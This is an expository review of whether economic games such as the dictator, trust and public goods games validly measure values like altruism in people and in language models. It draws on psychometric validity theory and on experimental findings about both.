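# Construct validity of economic games as measures of values in language models

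## What are economic games, and how are they given to language models?

An economic game is a short decision task with fixed rules and money at stake, in which one player's choice affects what another receives. Economists use these games to study how people treat each other when being generous means keeping less money. Researchers have recently given the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave one of the simplest games to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download and inspect. They told the model to divide $100 between itself and a partner, and to answer with only a whole number, the partner's share in dollars. On average the model gave away 46.4% of the money. A player who cared only about money would give nothing, so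 economists commonly treat the size of the gift as a measure of altruism, and by that measure the model is fairly altruistic.

No money moved and there was no partner, so whether that description is true depends on why the model prints numbers near 50. It may do so because training has left it with a general way of weighing other people's interests, or because sentences about dividing a sum between two people tend to end in halves. Zhang and colleagues draw much the same distinction, between a pattern that carries over to other social decisions and a response to cues in one setting. A gift of $46 is consistent with both explanations, but they lead to different expectations about the next task.

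### Five games and their payoffs

The games are meant to measure social preferences, which *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004), a guide for social scientists, defines as how people rank different allocations of material payoffs to themselves and others. The guide calls people "self-interested" only if they do not care about the outcomes of others. Experimenters look at how far real choices depart from each game's self-interested prediction, which is what such a person would do if all the other players were self-interested too.

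In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money with another, the recipient. A dictator who gives $40 out of $100 keeps $60, and a self-interested dictator would give nothing. The recipient must accept the division and cannot retaliate, so fear of the consequences cannot explain a gift, which is why the game became the standard measure of altruism. But Bartoš and Levely (2023) point out in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* that a dislike of inequality or a wish to comply with a norm may also explain why dictators give.

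In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of $100, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the proposer offers $40, the responder can accept, which leaves the proposer with $60, or reject, which leaves both with nothing. A self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, so a self-interested proposer who foresees this offers $1. Researchers usually treat the game as a test of fairness, but the lowest offer a responder will accept more exactly measures aversion to ending up with less than the other player. The proposer's offer is harder to interpret, because someone who expects any offer below $40 to be rejected has a selfish reason to offer $40. Some experimenters therefore also run a dictator game, in which the recipient can't reject the offer, to see how much proposers still give.

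The trust game has an investor and a trustee. The investor chooses how much money to send, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee chooses how much to send back. If the investor sends $50 out of $100, the trustee receives $150; if the trustee then returns $60, the investor finishes with $110 and the trustee with $90. A self-interested trustee returns nothing, and a self-interested investor who expects that sends nothing, so both miss the gain from the tripling. Researchers usually treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of reciprocity, or trustworthiness. Bartoš and Levely list other things that could affect how much the investor sends, including altruism, attitudes to risk and a specific dislike of betrayal.

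In the public goods game, several players each decide how much of their money to put into a common pot, which grows and is then split equally among everyone. In a common version for language models, four players start with $20 each and the pot doubles, so every player receives half of the total contributed. A player who contributes c dollars to a total of C ends with 20 − c + 0.5 × C. Each player finishes with $40 if all four contribute everything and $20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player gets $50 and the others get $30 each. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the contributor but $2 to the group as a whole, so the self-interested contribution is $0. Researchers usually describe the game as a measure of cooperation.

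The prisoner's dilemma is the same problem for two people with two options, and Bartoš and Levely note that a two-player public goods game reduces to it. For example, if each player has $20 to contribute or keep, and each receives three quarters of the pot, two contributors get $30 each and two keepers get $20 each. When only one contributes, the contributor gets $15 and the keeper gets $35. Keeping pays better whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players keep their money and end up $10 worse off each than two cooperators. Researchers again interpret contributing as cooperation.

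Researchers do not always agree on these labels. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) treats the trust game as a measure of reciprocity and beliefs about partners. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) assigns trust, fairness, altruism and reciprocity to the game's two roles. One number cannot separate these four attributes, whether the player is a person or a language model.

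### How a game becomes a prompt

A prompt is the text that a model receives. It usually consists of a system message that sets the model's general role and a user message that contains the task. For the dictator game, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a system message describing a helpful assistant, a greeting that proposed a game, and then the rules with a worked example in which the dictator keeps $60 and gives $40. The prompt asked for one concrete choice in double square brackets, so that a script could find it. Such details vary between studies. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same wording but left out the worked example, so the model did not see a $40 gift before choosing.

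Some replies are unusable because the model declines to play, ignores the format or names an amount outside the range. Researchers commonly discard these replies and ask again until they have enough valid ones. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published experiments and found that only four reported the share of invalid replies. The omission matters because a refusal to play is also behaviour.

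The same prompt can produce different answers because a language model usually picks each token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) at random. It computes a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its score and T is the temperature. If the score for "50" exceeds the score for "0" by 2, the model prints "50" about seven times as often as "0" at temperature 1, and about 55 times as often at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities as the model computed them, which is why *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) used it for trust games with 20 models.

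Researchers ask the model the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, to get a distribution of choices. Jackson and colleagues collected ten replies for each prompt, Saxena and colleagues 50, and Wang and colleagues 100. Zhang and colleagues calculated an average from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling repeatedly. They took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one and computed the weighted average. If "50" had a probability of 0.9 and "10" a probability of 0.1, the recorded gift would be $46, even though the model would answer only "50" or "10".

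A distribution of this sort looks like the results of a human experiment but arises differently. The spread of gifts from a hundred human dictators reflects differences between people, whereas a hundred replies from one model are closer to one respondent answering a hundred times with no memory of the earlier answers. Often the replies hardly vary. In Wang and colleagues' baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave exactly $50 every time.

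To get more varied responses, or to see how much behaviour will change, researchers add a persona prompt, which tells the model what kind of person or agent to be. When Zhang and colleagues changed a single word in the prompt, the model gave 49.1% on average as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% as a "selfish" one. Jackson and colleagues used numerical profiles, such as altruism 2 out of 5 and risk aversion 4 out of 5. Any statement about a model's altruism is therefore about the model under some description, even if that description is only of a helpful assistant.

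Whether the model writes anything before it answers also matters. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason first and then choose. Dong and colleagues ran each of their games both with this kind of prompt and with a request for the answer alone. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through intermediate steps by default because their developers trained them to. When a model reasons first, its final answer depends on the particular reasoning it wrote, and researchers can no longer read the choice from the probabilities of the first token.

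### Three purposes that need different evidence

People run these experiments for different reasons, and a result that serves one can be useless for another.

Some researchers want language models to stand in for human subjects. Saxena and colleagues test whether AI models could replace people in surveys and economic simulations, and *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares groups of models with groups of people in public goods, ultimatum and repeated dilemma games. For this purpose, a model's answers need to match the whole distribution of human answers, not only the most common one. Suppose that 40% of people give $50, 30% give $25 and 30% give nothing, while a model always gives $50. One test that Saxena and colleagues use draws a model answer and a human answer at random, and the model wins if its answer is the more common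 one among humans. This model wins 60% of the time, while a second human scored by the same rule would win only 24% of the time, so the model scores higher than a real person. Measuring the distance between the two distributions shows the mismatch, because the model's answers would have to move by $22.50 on average to match the human ones. Whether the model has values doesn't matter for this purpose, since a table of past human choices would work as well.

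Other researchers want to describe the model itself, and for them the human data are largely irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues cite an average gift of about 28% among people playing the dictator game. Llama's 46.4% imitates that poorly, but the gap does not bear on whether Llama has anything that could be called altruism. Showing altruism would require evidence that a disposition behind the gift also shapes Llama's choices when the wording, the stakes or the game changes. Jackson and colleagues distinguish modelling people from describing the model. Their profiles reproduce human play closely, which is enough for modelling people, but they warn that raising the altruism score from 3 to 4 may not change the model's inner workings in a way that corresponds to the human notion of altruism.

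A third question is how a model will behave when a company lets it negotiate, buy or assess loan applications. Dong and colleagues approach the games in this way, as tests of a decision maker making a choice that someone has delegated to it. For this purpose, behaviour in the test matters only if it predicts behaviour in deployment, and a crude rule such as "halve whatever is on the table" might predict that very well without any altruism behind it. Giving also has a different meaning here, because an agent that gives away half of its client's money is being generous at someone else's expense. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) studies what people regard as proper conduct when a model plays dictator and ultimatum games on their behalf.

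### The vocabulary of measurement

Psychologists have long had to ask whether a test measures what it is named for, and their terms apply to economic games too. A *construct* is an attribute that researchers infer from behaviour because nobody observes it directly. Here the $46 is the behaviour and altruism is the construct. *Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under conditions that differ only in ways that should not matter, as when a dictator gives about the same amount on Tuesday as on Monday. GPT-4o's hundred gifts of $50 are perfectly repeatable, but they don't show what the game measured.

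*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. In the dictator game, the question is whether the gift reflects altruism or something else, such as a habit of cutting things in half. One kind of evidence is *convergent validity*, which is agreement between different measures of the same construct. For example, those who give more as dictators should also score higher on a good altruism questionnaire. *Discriminant validity* is low agreement between measures of different constructs. If gifts rose and fell with skill at arithmetic, that would count against reading them as a measure of altruism. *Criterion validity* is agreement between a score and behaviour outside the test that the construct should predict, for instance between gifts in the laboratory and donations to charity. The company with a negotiating agent most needs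 this last kind of evidence.

Comparing people with models also requires *measurement invariance*, which means that a test relates to its construct in the same way in both populations. For example, $46 from a student and $46 from a language model would indicate the same amount of altruism. Without measurement invariance, the numbers behind a claim like "the model is more altruistic than the average person" may not be on the same scale.

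## How well do economic games measure values in people?

Comparing a model's gift of $46 with the average person's gift of about $28 makes sense only if the person's gift measures altruism. The evidence that it does is mixed. People who are generous in one economic game tend to be generous in others, so the games seem to measure something lasting about the player. But people's choices in the games are only weakly related to what they do outside the laboratory.

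### What people choose

The average of about 28% comes from Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), a meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments. Few people gave that amount. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything.

How much people give changes from game to game, even among the same players. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, recruited 363 people in London, mostly current and former students, to play the standard games for £10 each. As dictators, 37% gave nothing and 25% gave half. As proposers in the ultimatum game, only 3% offered nothing and 37% offered half, which suggests that fear of rejection accounts for some of the apparent fairness. Responders rejected 14% of the offers. Investors in the trust game sent anything from nothing to the full £10, most often £2, and nearly half of the trustees sent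 nothing back. In the public goods game, 21% of players contributed nothing and 21% contributed everything.

These figures also depend heavily on procedure. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith found in the 1990s that dictators gave about half as much when not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. Bohnet and Frey (1999) let dictators see the recipient and learn a little about them, and average giving rose to 52%. The 28% average therefore depends on the mix of experimental designs as well as on the people who played.

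### Evidence for a lasting trait

If a generous gift in one game reflects a person's values, that person should also be generous in other games and on other days. Researchers check this with correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that one score does not help predict the other. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so two measures with a correlation of 0.5 share a quarter of their variation.

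Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) had 576 people each make four decisions, one each as a dictator, an investor, a trustee and a contributor to a public good. The same people played games in which they could pay to punish others. A factor analysis, which sorts measures into groups that rise and fall together, put the four cooperative decisions in one group and the punishing decisions in another. The researchers concluded that people have a "cooperative phenotype", a general and stable inclination to give something up to benefit others. They added that decisions in each game are also influenced by factors specific to that game, such as expectations about the other player.

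Later work supports the core of this finding. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, had 276 people in Miami play six rounds in each decision-making role of the dictator and trust games. After statistically removing the noise between rounds, they found correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 between giving, trusting and returning money. Most of the correlations between game decisions in the London sample were also positive and statistically significant. Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2020), in *Cooperation in public goods games predicts behaviour in incentive-matched binary dilemmas*, report a similar link between public goods contributions and simpler two-option choices.

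Even if these correlations are accurate, they may not reflect a general trait. In every one of these games, a person receives money from an experimenter and decides whether to share it with an anonymous stranger they will never meet again. As McAuliffe and colleagues point out, the games could correlate because people have a consistent way of handling that odd situation, which might not affect how they behave elsewhere.

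The evidence on stability over time is less encouraging for single games. When 200 of the Miami participants came back at least a week later, average dictator giving had fallen from 36% to 29% and the average share returned by trustees from 42% to 36%, although investors sent as much as before. These falls mean that having played before changes how people play, though individuals could still rank in the same order. Over gaps of several years, the ranking also becomes less stable. Chuang and Schechter (2015) reviewed studies that tested the same people repeatedly and found that individuals' choices in such experiments were often unstable.

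Psychologists have a more reliable instrument, which measures *social value orientation*, the weight that a person puts on someone else's outcome relative to their own. In the version by Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), a person answers six questions, each offering nine ways to allocate money to themselves and an unknown other. One question runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to the reverse, and another from 100 and 50 to 85 each. The researchers average the six amounts for oneself (S) and the six for the other (O), and turn them into an angle:

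angle = arctan[(O − 50) / (S − 50)]

Murphy and colleagues subtract 50 from each average because the endpoints of the questions lie on a circle centred on 50 for each person. Someone whose choices average 80 for themselves and 70 for the other scores arctan(20/30), or about 34 degrees. A person who always takes the most money, and helps the other only when it costs nothing, scores about 8 degrees. They call people below −12 degrees competitive, because these people will give up money to stay ahead, those between −12 and roughly 22 individualistic, those between roughly 22 and 57 prosocial, and those above that range altruistic. In a dictator game, individualistic and competitive people look the same because both keep everything. When people took the test twice, their angles correlated at about 0.9.

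Social value orientation predicts play in other games moderately well. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009) combined 82 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 with cooperation in social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Questionnaires about broad personality traits predict play less well. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) assembled 3,523 correlations from 770 studies of personality and behaviour in economic games. Traits that sound closely related to the games, such as agreeableness and honesty-humility (a disposition to be fair and sincere), correlated with prosocial choices at only about 0.1 to 0.2. They suggest this is partly because different games allow different traits to influence choices. A person's readiness to exploit others, for instance, matters most in a game where exploitation is possible.

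### Other reasons for generous choices

Even a stable tendency to give may be a wish to comply with a norm, and *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* sets out a simple model of how this could work. In the model, falling short of a norm carries a psychological cost that grows with the square of the shortfall. For a dictator with $100 and a norm of giving half, the utility of giving an amount c below $50 is

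U = 100 − c − γ(50 − c)²

where γ is the strength of the person's wish to comply. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best choice, c = 50 − 1/(2γ). A person with γ = 0.05 gives $40, one with γ = 0.02 gives $25, and anyone with γ of 0.01 or less gives nothing. The recipient's welfare appears nowhere in the formula, yet it reproduces most of the range of gifts that experimenters see. It cannot explain the 5% who give everything away, because nobody in the model gives more than the norm requires.

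Experiments that let dictators take money as well as give it can test between these accounts. List (2007) started both players with $5 and gave the dictator another $5 to share. When dictators could only give, 71% gave something. That fell to 35% when they could also take $1 from the other player, and to 10% when they could take up to $5. If people cared only about the final amounts, someone who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing should still prefer it when taking is possible, because all the earlier outcomes are still available. But the option to take makes giving nothing, the meanest act in the ordinary game, seem fairly decent. Bardsley (2008) found a similar drop in giving. Engel's meta-analysis had reported no significant effect of an option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-examined the data and found that the option lowered giving substantially.

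Altruism may play some part, since some dictators in List's experiment gave money when they could have taken it. But the size of a gift doesn't reliably measure how altruistic people are, because the same group would look generous or greedy depending on which options the experimenter offered.

Another problem is that some players do not understand public goods games. Andreoni (1995) paid one group of players by how their earnings ranked against the other players', not by the earnings themselves. This fixed the total pay, and contributing could only lower a player's rank, so neither selfish players nor those who wanted the whole group to earn more had a reason to contribute, yet people still did. Andreoni compared them with players who were paid normally but also saw their ranks, and estimated that about half of the cooperation in the ordinary game came from kindness and half from confusion.

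Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play a public-goods game with computers, whose welfare nobody has a reason to protect. Players fell into the same types as they do with human partners, including "conditional cooperators", who contribute more when the others contribute more. Those who misunderstood how to earn the most money contributed more, and the usual comprehension questions did not screen them out. This is a problem for any study that interprets contributions as concern for the group. It does not apply directly to the dictator game, where players can easily understand that giving money away leaves them with less.

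But people can understand the rules of a simple game and still disagree about what sort of situation they are in. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked 600 Americans who had passed comprehension checks which everyday situation each game reminded them of. For the dictator game, about a fifth thought of charity, while others thought of sharing with friends, of parents and children, or of a boss and an employee. Research assistants sorted the answers into categories, and the answers of two randomly chosen people had an 84% chance of falling into different ones. In the trust game, almost 30% of those deciding how much to send thought of something involving no other person, such as gambling or buying shares. For them, the amount sent may measure risk-taking more than trust.

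Dictators who associated the game with a social situation gave 38.6 points out of 100 on average, compared with 31.1 for the rest. Those who thought of charity gave less than those who thought of other social situations, possibly because people expect to see their friends and families again. Detemple also found that giving was related to answers on a questionnaire about past good deeds among people who had thought of charity or of helping in the abstract, but not among those who had thought of friends or of parenting. The groups in this comparison were small. People named their associations after choosing how much to give, so some may have picked one that justified their choice. But self-justification can't easily explain why playing the trust game first more than doubled the share of people who saw the dictator game as charity.

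### Behaviour outside the laboratory

People most want to conclude from these games that a generous player is a generous person. Levitt and List (2007), summarised by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, gave six reasons to doubt this. Laboratory subjects know that an experimenter is watching, and their choices may not stay anonymous. The context and stakes differ from those of everyday life. Volunteers for experiments are an unusual group, and the rules restrict what they can do and how long they have to do it. Any of these could make people behave better, or just differently, in the laboratory than outside it.

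Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether decisions in economic games predict behaviour outside them. A day or more after playing the games, participants came back for an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and small change, and met a stranger on the way out. Depending on the week, the stranger asked for help carrying boxes, to borrow a phone, or for a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research. The participants did not know that this was part of the experiment. Only one of the 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour in these encounters was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. That correlation was between the amount sent in the trust game and donations to the children's charity, and it has no obvious explanation.

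That result rules out a strong relationship more convincingly than a weak one. Each participant met only one of the strangers, so between 44 and 73 people faced each situation. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.14 would fail to reach significance about five times in six. Earlier studies suggest that 0.14 is realistic. The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), added a meta-analysis of earlier comparisons between laboratory and field. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the average correlation in that meta-analysis was 0.14 and that 39.7% of the correlations were significant. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. The true correlation may be even lower,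 since journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones.

Some individual studies have successfully used games to predict behaviour outside the laboratory. *Lab Measures of Other-Regarding Preferences Can Predict Some Related on-the-Job Behaviour* (2015) used costly cooperation in a laboratory game to predict cooperation by the same people at work. Such predictions generally work for some related behaviours but not others.

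Validation is difficult partly because researchers have not agreed on what the games should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 articles in leading economics journals that used the games. They found that 34 named real-world settings to which the results might apply, ranging from charity and tipping to health care, taxation and military action. Researchers can dismiss a missing correlation with one of these settings by saying that the game was never meant to predict it, and can usually think of an analogy to explain a correlation after finding one. To make such tests less arbitrary, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla compiled a list of the settings that specialists expect each game to predict.

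Economic games predict behavior better when they resemble the setting in which the behavior occurs. Wang and Navarro-Martinez changed the dictator game step by step by replacing the student recipient with someone in real need, having the dictators earn their money, and having them give it face to face. Participants later crossed a university square where a woman was collecting for charity. As the game gained these features, giving in it tracked donations in the square much more closely. But the changes did not help predict who would follow a link in an email about volunteering, which the same people received a few weeks later. A realistic game seems to measure how someone behaves when a person asks them for money, which is much narrower than altruism.

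### Does measurement error explain the weak correlations?

Defenders of the games reasonably reply that a single decision is a noisy measure. So is a single encounter with a charity collector, since a generous person may be in a hurry. Noise pulls correlations towards zero. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If generosity in games and generosity in life truly correlate at 0.4, and the reliabilities are 0.5 for one game and 0.3 for one encounter, the observed correlation would be 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.15, which is almost exactly what the meta-analysis found.

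Averaging many observations reduces measurement error, since the errors in individual observations partly cancel. In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May gave thousands of American schoolchildren practical tests of honesty and helpfulness. One test of helpfulness correlated with another at only about 0.2, and psychologists long cited this result as proof that character depends on the situation. Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley (1983) pointed out that a combined score from the helpfulness tests correlated at 0.5 to 0.6 with the children's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates.

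McAuliffe and colleagues tested whether combining decisions makes economic games better measures of altruism and trustworthiness. They compared people's choices with questionnaires completed by the participants and by their friends and relatives. Averaging over rounds of one game did not help. The six dictator decisions agreed closely with one another, and the researchers removed the remaining noise statistically, but dictator giving still correlated at only 0.04 with self-reported altruism and 0.03 with altruism as reported by friends and relatives. Random error therefore can't explain the low correlations. Combining different games helped more. The component shared by the dictator and trust games correlated at 0.20 with self-reported altruism, and at 0.17 with altruism and 0.33 with trustworthiness as reported by friends and relatives. This suggests that the dictator game is a weak measure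 mainly because of factors specific to that game, so adding one round of a different game would improve the measure more than adding ten rounds of the same one.

However, the gain shrank when McAuliffe and colleagues repeated the analysis with choices from the second session. The correlation with self-reported trust dropped from 0.21 to zero, and the one with self-reported altruism dropped from 0.20 to 0.10. Friends' and relatives' reports of trustworthiness still correlated with play, at 0.24. The researchers suspect that experience changes what the games measure, as players stop applying habits from everyday life and start treating the task as a game.

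### Which uses the human evidence supports

Economic games work well for comparing conditions. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to give anonymously or in public, individual differences average out, and the difference between the groups shows how anonymity affects giving in that setting. This comparison doesn't depend much on whether the gift is a good measure of anyone's altruism.

The findings from Miami suggest that individuals are better scored with a battery of different games, or an instrument like the social value orientation test, than with any one game. Even a battery supports only modest claims about a person's character. Someone who wants to predict a particular behaviour, such as donating to a street collector, will do better with a game built to resemble it.

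Comparing the values of different populations is even harder, because measurement invariance fails if the groups interpret the game differently. Detemple found that older Americans were more likely than younger ones to see the dictator game as a situation between parents and children, and less likely to see it as one between a boss and an employee. If the two age groups gave different amounts, it might only be because they had different situations in mind.

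## What would show that a game measures a model's values?

A single game is a weak measure of character even in people, and any validity it has there does not automatically carry over to language models. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have to check validity again whenever they use an instrument for a new purpose or on a new population. They warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for humans.

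They also want researchers to write down a definition before building a test. Altruism has many meanings, so researchers have to choose one and say which observable behaviour would count. If altruism means giving up money to benefit another person with nothing to gain in return, a gift in the dictator game counts, but money sent in the trust game does not, because the investor may hope for a profit. Anyone who thinks altruism requires caring about the recipient can object to the definition at this stage, before anyone debates the prompts.

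AI researchers often don't show that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what was intended, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

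### A network of predictions

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of how to gather evidence about something nobody can observe directly. A construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it appears, which Cronbach and Meehl call a *nomological network*. Some laws connect the construct to other constructs, and some must connect it to things people can observe. To validate a test, a researcher derives predictions from the network and checks them.

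Their example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but ambitious students would sweat too. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by students who live with the test-taker, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class or career goals, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

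A similar network for altruism in a language model might predict that the model gives more when the recipient is poorer, and more when each dollar it gives up brings the recipient three. Changing the recipient's name from "Player B" to "Player 2" should make no difference. These predictions can distinguish altruism from a habit of cutting sums in half, which would fit the prediction about names but not the other two.

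Such work establishes a degree of validity. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic. If creativity has nothing to do with such knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with solving problems in a laboratory, a first guess is that at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share is then between 36% and 84%, and more studies can narrow the range.

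When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers some freedom to blame the test or revise the theory, but they say that nobody can keep claiming that a test measures a construct after repeated negative results. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's programme, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. A researcher who gives a model a test designed for humans may be using one that nobody has properly validated for humans.

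### Separating the trait from the format

Two tests can agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) therefore treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. To separate their effects, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

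Suppose a researcher scores many language models on altruism and patience, two traits that should be unrelated. In the money format, each model says how much of $100 it would give to a stranger (altruism) or leave in a savings account for a year (patience). In the questionnaire format, it rates its agreement with statements about sharing or waiting. The researcher averages so many replies that no random noise remains, so the reliabilities on the table's diagonal are 1.00. All the numbers in the table are invented.

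| Invented correlations | Altruism, money | Patience, money | Altruism, questionnaire | Patience, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism, money | 1.00 | | | |
| Patience, money | 0.70 | 1.00 | | |
| Altruism, questionnaire | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | |
| Patience, questionnaire | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

A researcher who had collected only the two altruism measures would see a correlation of 0.30 and might report convergent validity. But altruism and patience correlate at 0.70 when both use the money format. Models that give a lot also save a lot, although all that the two tasks have in common is that they ask for a number up to 100. A simple formula reproduces the whole table:

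score = √0.3 × trait + √0.7 × format

Here "trait" is the model's level of altruism or patience, and "format" is its general tendency to answer high or low in that format. The two are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The two altruism measures share only the trait, so they correlate at √0.3 × √0.3 = 0.3. The two money measures share only the format, so they correlate at 0.7. Altruism in the money format and patience in the questionnaire share neither, so they correlate at 0. The trait therefore accounts for 30% of the variation in scores and the format for 70%. If one model gives $20 more than another, the main reason is probably that it tends to name larger numbers.

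Even if altruism and patience are related, that would not make the measure valid. If both formats capture the traits equally well, a perfect correlation between the traits would account for only 0.3 of the 0.7, and the format would have to account for the rest. A relation between the traits would also appear across formats, where the table has zeros.

Campbell and Fiske's rule is that a measure of a trait should correlate more strongly with measures of the same trait by other methods than with measures of other traits by the same method. They thought most tests failed it. In one data set they reprint, schoolchildren were rated by their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and also took a word-association test for each trait. The two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16, while the classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. The classmates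 seem to have mostly rated their general opinion of each child.

Language models show signs of the same problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote questions about tendencies that language models actually show, such as refusing harmless requests. The models answered some questions with ratings and others by choosing among four options in a scenario. The rating scales had reliabilities of 0.93 or higher. Yet when Contreras ranked the models on the same tendency by ratings and by scenarios, the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.07. Each tendency had only five scenario questions, so noise may explain part of the disagreement, but the rating scales' high reliability did not guarantee that they measured the same thing as the scenarios.

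*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. The models may really differ along one broad dimension, or they may differ in how they fill in questionnaires. Questionnaires alone cannot show which. A set of economic games would have the same weakness, because models answer the dictator, trust and public goods games with an amount of money. If results agree across these games, researchers still need to check them against a different kind of task, such as choosing which of two emails to send to a colleague who needs help.

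### From the meaning of a score to its cause

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. Calling the dictator game valid is therefore incomplete without saying for which conclusion or use. Someone could conclude from the same gift in the game that a model is altruistic or that it will concede too much in a negotiation, and each conclusion needs its own evidence.

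Messick describes two ways a conclusion drawn from a test can be wrong. First, the test may be too narrow for its construct. The dictator game, for example, is too narrow a test of altruism if altruism includes spending effort on someone or telling them an unwelcome truth. Second, scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. One of Messick's examples is a reading test whose passage some pupils already know. Economic games carry a similar risk, because they appear in many textbooks and papers that a model may have been trained on.

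*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. It concludes that validation research should study how the attribute produces the score, rather than how the score correlates with other attributes.

Whether a game appears to measure a model's values could depend on which account of validity researchers use. Suppose some developers train their models on a lot of text in which people split money evenly and describe themselves as kind. Those models would give more in the dictator game than other models and also score higher on an altruism questionnaire. The correlation would fit Cronbach and Meehl's network, although the models might have two separate habits and no concern for anyone. Adding more measures to the network might eventually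 reveal this, but Borsboom and colleagues would ask from the start what inside the model produces the gift. Researchers can investigate that by changing a model's activations and observing its choices, though a change that raises gifts may only make the model choose larger numbers in general.

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, and makes no claim about whether a psychological state underlies it. This is a reasonable way to describe behaviour, but if "altruism" is only a name for the pattern of large gifts, it cannot also explain why the model gives them.

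### Who are the respondents?

Every correlation discussed so far requires respondents who differ from one another. A psychologist can recruit several hundred people, but a researcher studying one language model has to choose a substitute for them, and the meaning of a correlation depends on that choice.

A whole model is perhaps the closest equivalent of a person. A correlation across models shows whether those that give more as dictators also return more as trustees, but there are few models to compare. Contreras collected about 258,000 answers by asking each question 30 times, but counted only 25 respondents because repeated answers from one model are not independent. With 25 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. Treating 100 replies from each of 25 models as 2,500 respondents would make the uncertainty look about ten times smaller than it is.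 Even 25 may overstate the number of independent respondents, since models from the same developer share much of their training.

A correlation across models is also weak evidence about how any one of them works. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a statistical model of the differences between people does not describe what happens within each person. Similarly, more generous models might also be more trusting, even if an instruction that made one of them more generous made it less trusting.

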